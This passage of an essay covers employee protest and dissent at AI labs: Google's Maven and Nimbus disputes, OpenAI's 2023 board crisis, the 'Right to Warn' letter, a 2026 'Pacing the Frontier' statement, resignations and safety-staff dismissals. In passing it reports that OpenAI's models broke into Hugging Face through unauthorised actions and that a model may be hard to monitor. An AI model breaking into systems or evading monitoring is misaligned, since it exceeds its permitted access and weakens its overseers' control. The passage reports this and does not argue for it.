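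Google had also become less tolerant of protest. In April 2024 it fired about 50 people after sit-ins at its offices over Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google said they had disrupted work, while the organisers said some of them had not taken part. A sit-in is more disruptive than a letter, so Google might have treated the signers of the 2018 letter the same way in 2024 as it did in 2018.

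Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to let it use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to give up its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. By 27 February more than 300 Google employees and more than 60 at OpenAI had signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their own leaders to keep to the same limits. The signers warned that the government was playing the companies off against one another. They hoped the letter would assure each company that its rivals' staff would also resist.

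OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night. Sam Altman said it ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. Critics doubted the wording, and within days he conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and tightened its surveillance terms. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned on 7 March because she thought the company had not deliberated enough about surveillance and lethal autonomy. In April more than 600 Google employees asked Pichai to refuse classified military work. The next day, news outlets reported that Google had agreed to do such work.

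Staff at OpenAI may have helped to win stricter wording, but neither company refused the work. Maven had been a small contract for Google, and the government did not punish the company for leaving it. In 2026 the Pentagon responded to Anthropic's refusal by labelling the company a supply-chain risk, so executives elsewhere could see that they might be punished for refusing.

### The price of speaking at OpenAI

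AI staff used their power most effectively in November 2023, to defend OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had dismissed him, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. About 700 of some 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. He was back within five days, and most of the directors left. Microsoft had offered the employees jobs, so they ran little risk, and many had money at stake in a planned sale of staff shares.

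This episode matters to anyone who relies on a lab's board. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to remove the chief executive, but they could not use it once nearly all the builders sided with him.

People who criticised OpenAI took greater risks. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher there, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly. He refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from ever criticising it, although he believed that refusing could cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, or some 85% of his family's wealth. After Vox reported on the agreements in May, Altman apologised. OpenAI released former staff from the restriction and said it would not take back their shares, so Kokotajlo kept his.

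In June he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They made four requests of AI companies:

1. Do not use agreements that forbid criticism about risks.
2. Give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation.
3. Support a culture of open criticism.
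4. Do not retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed.

The four signers who still worked at OpenAI all withheld their names. OpenAI answered that it welcomed debate and already had an anonymous hotline. According to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, it had also announced a new Safety and Security Committee a week earlier. The company had met part of the first request before the letter appeared, so Kokotajlo's refusal and the press coverage deserve more credit for that than the letter does. But the signers helped put whistleblower protection on legislators' agenda, and legislators have since met some of the letter's other requests.

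Jan Leike had left OpenAI in May and soon joined Anthropic. *OpenAI Exodus* recounts his complaint that OpenAI was neglecting safety work well beyond that of his Superalignment team, including the work its next generation of models would need.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another member of that team, lost his job in April 2024. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises his account, in which he had refused to sign the letter against the board and had written a memo about what he regarded as poor security. OpenAI accused him of leaking. He said he had only sent three outside researchers a document about preparing for advanced AI, after removing anything sensitive. The company said it appreciated the concerns he had raised but that they had not led to his departure.

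Google had a similar dispute in December 2020 with Timnit Gebru, who co-led its team on AI ethics. Managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take the names of Google staff off it. She set conditions for complying, and the company announced that it had accepted her resignation, but she said Google had fired her. More than 2,000 employees signed a protest, and Pichai apologised that the affair had made people doubt their place at Google. Gebru did not return.

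Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes reorganisations like those at OpenAI as a common answer to such protests.

### The letter that executives signed

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several labs published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control, and that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

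The first news reports counted more than 1,000 signers. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list that day, when it had 1,134. Within a few days the count reached 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces one estimate of how much of each workforce had signed by the first evening:

| Company | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
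|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are a poor guide to opinion. Someone who hadn't signed by the first evening might have disagreed with the letter, thought it too weak, not heard of it or feared for her job.

The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI said that the world might at some point need to pace AI development, and Anthropic said it supported the petition. Meta declined to comment, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). The Decoder reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement.

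The letter is hard to call dissent, if dissent means objecting to an employer's course, because the signers asked nothing of their employers. Signing a petition that the chief executive has already signed also takes little courage. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, said they wanted the option of a later pause rather than an immediate one. Companies may also gain from such a letter, because it makes them look responsible and any rules that follow would bind their rivals too.

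Yet 267 of the 1,134 people on the copied list, nearly a quarter, signed anonymously. Some may have only wanted to avoid attention, but others probably thought that signing by name could hurt them even with their leaders' names at the top.

Some of the published comments were critical. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, wrote that building machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them was "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Others were more guarded. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Danny Sawyer of Google feared that a badly designed attempt at pacing could do more harm than good.

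The organisers collected all these names by choosing words that people who disagreed could accept. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, called the result "softpedaling". He compared the signers to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge will collapse but announce that it could greatly improve commuting. In thezvi's view, the ambiguity was deliberate and right, because a call to stop would have lost many signatures. Both may be correct, since a statement has to be less candid for executives to sign it, but their signatures attract attention.

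Several signers do the same kind of work as the engineer in the running example. David Clyde, who works on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) at OpenAI, wrote that he was afraid of every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. His colleague Geoff Penington wrote, "I used to wish it was easier to find big training wins", and added that he now half wished it were harder. These builders regard the consequences as their concern, but they don't think they can deal with the danger by themselves, so they want governments to create a body that could.

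A builder who signed has stated publicly that nobody yet has the means to slow the whole field down, so she can no longer use the excuse that the people in charge have the matter under control.

The letter's effects are hard to separate from those of the break-in. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions, partly in response to such concerns. But OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August, a month after the letter, it had begun training a model much more powerful than any it had released.

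Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, hoped for a slower effect. He thought coordination would become possible once people at every lab, and in both China and the United States, knew that the others also wanted to slow down. Kokotajlo, who now writes forecasts about AI, became more optimistic after the letter came out.

### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

Six weeks later one of the signers, Jacob Coxon, quit. Coxon, 27, had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Hajdari (2026), in *A gamble with our lives*, dates his resignation to Tuesday 8 September. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, dates his posts to the same day, but Nolan reports that he announced his departure on the Monday.

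Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought staff at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake, while those at Anthropic had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful. He asked other researchers whether they should stay quiet because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. Unlike Leike, he left the industry, giving up his salary and any unvested shares while Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion.

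Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Neither company immediately answered the Associated Press, but two of his former colleagues replied publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right and that people there "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to develop one.

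Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, stressed that he was speaking only for himself. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said they continue because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He also wrote that researchers have methods that "nudge" models towards better behaviour, but no reliable way to align them.

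Two senior researchers who confirm part of what a departing colleague says while still working for the company are much harder to dismiss than he is, because readers can easily assume that someone who has just resigned is bitter or badly informed. Neither researcher can prove that AI will kill anyone, and a probability like Hubinger's is a personal judgement, but they are good witnesses to what people inside the lab believe.

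Members of Congress reacted within two days. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported that lawmakers were calling for new rules, and one House Democrat said Congress should "act with urgency" (Solender, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that sources thought only a bill that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing had a chance before 2027. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Josh Hawley proposed making companies liable for attacks by their AI agents (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). By early December, Congress had passed none of the main frontier AI bills.

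Some lawmakers had been pushing for a ban on superintelligence before Coxon resigned, but he gave these efforts publicity. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that he would testify alongside representatives of AI companies on 5 October, at the request of the New York City Council's speaker, Julie Menin.

William Saunders, who also signed the 2024 letter, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that for long periods, weak security at OpenAI would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models. He was well placed to know about this problem, and the company could fix it. Coxon was asking the whole industry to change direction, which is much harder for any one company or legislature to bring about.

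### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Wang was a programme manager. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

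OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information. After they published a four-page letter on 8 October, the company responded that a thorough investigation had found they "violated clear policies", but it did not describe the violations. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged “breach of trust”* (2026) also reports the company's defence.

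*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the three fired employees deny misconduct and give different accounts of why they were fired. Korbak says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company accused her of opening an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni, who was working with other companies to ensure that advanced models can still be monitored, says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

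The dismissed researchers also deny leaking to *The Information*, which had reported on 1 September that OpenAI's Astra model might be hard to monitor. They said their abrupt dismissal was making colleagues afraid to speak, and they feared OpenAI would use it to justify giving outside auditors less access. On 23 October, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) still presented both accounts.

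Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the dismissed employees shared, what the rules said, and whether OpenAI had dismissed others for similar breaches. A company with valuable secrets must be able to dismiss people who mishandle them, and employees who broke a rule might sincerely believe they had done nothing wrong. But an employer that wanted to remove troublesome staff could also search for a breach of the rules, and would probably find one among people whose job was to pass information to outsiders.

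All three had signed the July letter, but so had more than 300 others at OpenAI, and the company had endorsed it. Their signatures are therefore unlikely to have led to the dismissals. If safety work was a factor, their dealings with outsiders are a more plausible cause.

Their warning about fear could come true even if OpenAI acted properly. Staff who don't know what their colleagues did wrong cannot tell which conversations with an auditor are safe, and the cautious ones will say less. That would leave METR and other evaluators with fewer of the facts they need to make reliable judgements. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing a clear list of what staff may tell outside evaluators, which would not require it to discuss the three cases.

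David Robinson, who worked on safety systems at OpenAI and had signed the July letter, has also left the company. His signature shows that he wanted the option of a slowdown, but not why he left.

### Leaving and staying

Coxon, Hubinger and Marks largely agreed about the danger but made different choices. Their jobs may explain part of the difference. Coxon worked on training models, while Hubinger and Marks work on making them safer, the kind of job Joe Carlsmith thinks can counteract the harm a lab does.

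The July signers gave several reasons for continuing their work. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said safety staff have to "sprint" every few months to prevent new risks, which they could hardly do from outside. An OpenAI employee who writes as viemccoy wants AI to help eliminate death and disease, and would resist a permanent pause. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, thinks a rapid acceleration might be dangerous and wants society to have a way to slow down, but he continues to train models in the meantime.

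Joseph's position is the closest to that of the engineer in the example, and the hardest to defend. Asking for a rule that binds everyone is a sensible response to a race, but until such a rule exists, every builder at every lab could give the same reason for carrying on. The reason is more convincing if she also makes a sacrifice to help bring the rule about, or has decided in advance what would make her stop.

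Employees who stay at an AI firm keep their access to information and can change details that outsiders never hear about. Their pay also gives them a reason to overrate their influence. Those who leave can speak more freely and have shown they mean it, but their knowledge soon goes out of date, and confidentiality agreements may still limit what they can say. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers without considering how this would affect the company. He told the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't.

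People who leave one lab for another still contribute to the race. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020, partly over how to develop AI safely, and founded Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's main competitors. Their departure created a lab that takes the danger more seriously, but it also added a company that has to keep up with the others. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler signed the 2024 letter as former OpenAI employees, and both appear under Anthropic in the July 2026 list.

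Unlike Joseph Rotblat, who left Los Alamos under orders of silence, Coxon could explain why he left. His departure had more effect because Hubinger and Marks stayed and could confirm what he said. An engineer who isn't ready to resign can likewise help a colleague who has, by saying publicly which of the colleague's claims are true.

An engineer can also refuse one task, as nine Google engineers did, and keep her job. Refusal is most likely to work when the task needs skills few others have and several people refuse together. Her position would be weaker if a coding agent could finish the task the same day.

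### Will builders keep their leverage?

Supporters of the July letter already worry about this. thezvi wrote that AI employees "will likely lose their leverage over time" and so should organise now. Joseph wrote that models do more of the work every month, including designing and analysing experiments. Alex Cloud, a researcher at Anthropic, used to write his own code and now gives Claude high-level instructions. He thinks AI development may eventually need almost no human input.

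Suppose a tenth of a lab's researchers resign. If people do all the research and contribute equally, the lab loses 10% of its output. If models do 80% of the research and can carry on without those who left, it loses only 10% of the remaining 20%, or 2%. A threat to resign would then put a fifth as much output at risk.

But if every experiment still needs a person to choose the question or check the answer, losing a tenth of those people could slow all the work by about a tenth, however much of the rest the models do. If a lab came to depend on fifty people for such decisions, fifty resignations could stop it, whereas in 2023 it took the threat of 700. Leverage may therefore become concentrated among a few people, probably senior and very well paid, before it disappears. Marks thinks senior people are the most worried, but they would also lose the most by resigning.

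What staff know gives them another kind of leverage. Saunders could tell the Senate about weak security at OpenAI because he had worked there, and it did not matter how easily the company could replace him. This leverage could also shrink if models run most of a lab's experiments, because fewer people would see what happens there and be able to testify about it.

Public opinion and government may matter more than either. A reader of thezvi's post on the July letter thought that staff letters work when they put pressure on management, as in 2023, but doubted that a letter could change government policy. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, found such letters very useful because officials know they lack expertise, and a credible public warning makes it easier for them to justify acting.

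Google's staff won a promise about weapons in 2018, but the company withdrew it when its priorities changed. If builders are losing leverage, the engineer and her colleagues would do better to use what they still have to seek protections that their managers cannot cancel alone, such as a law, or a contract that gives an outside auditor continuing access to the lab's work.
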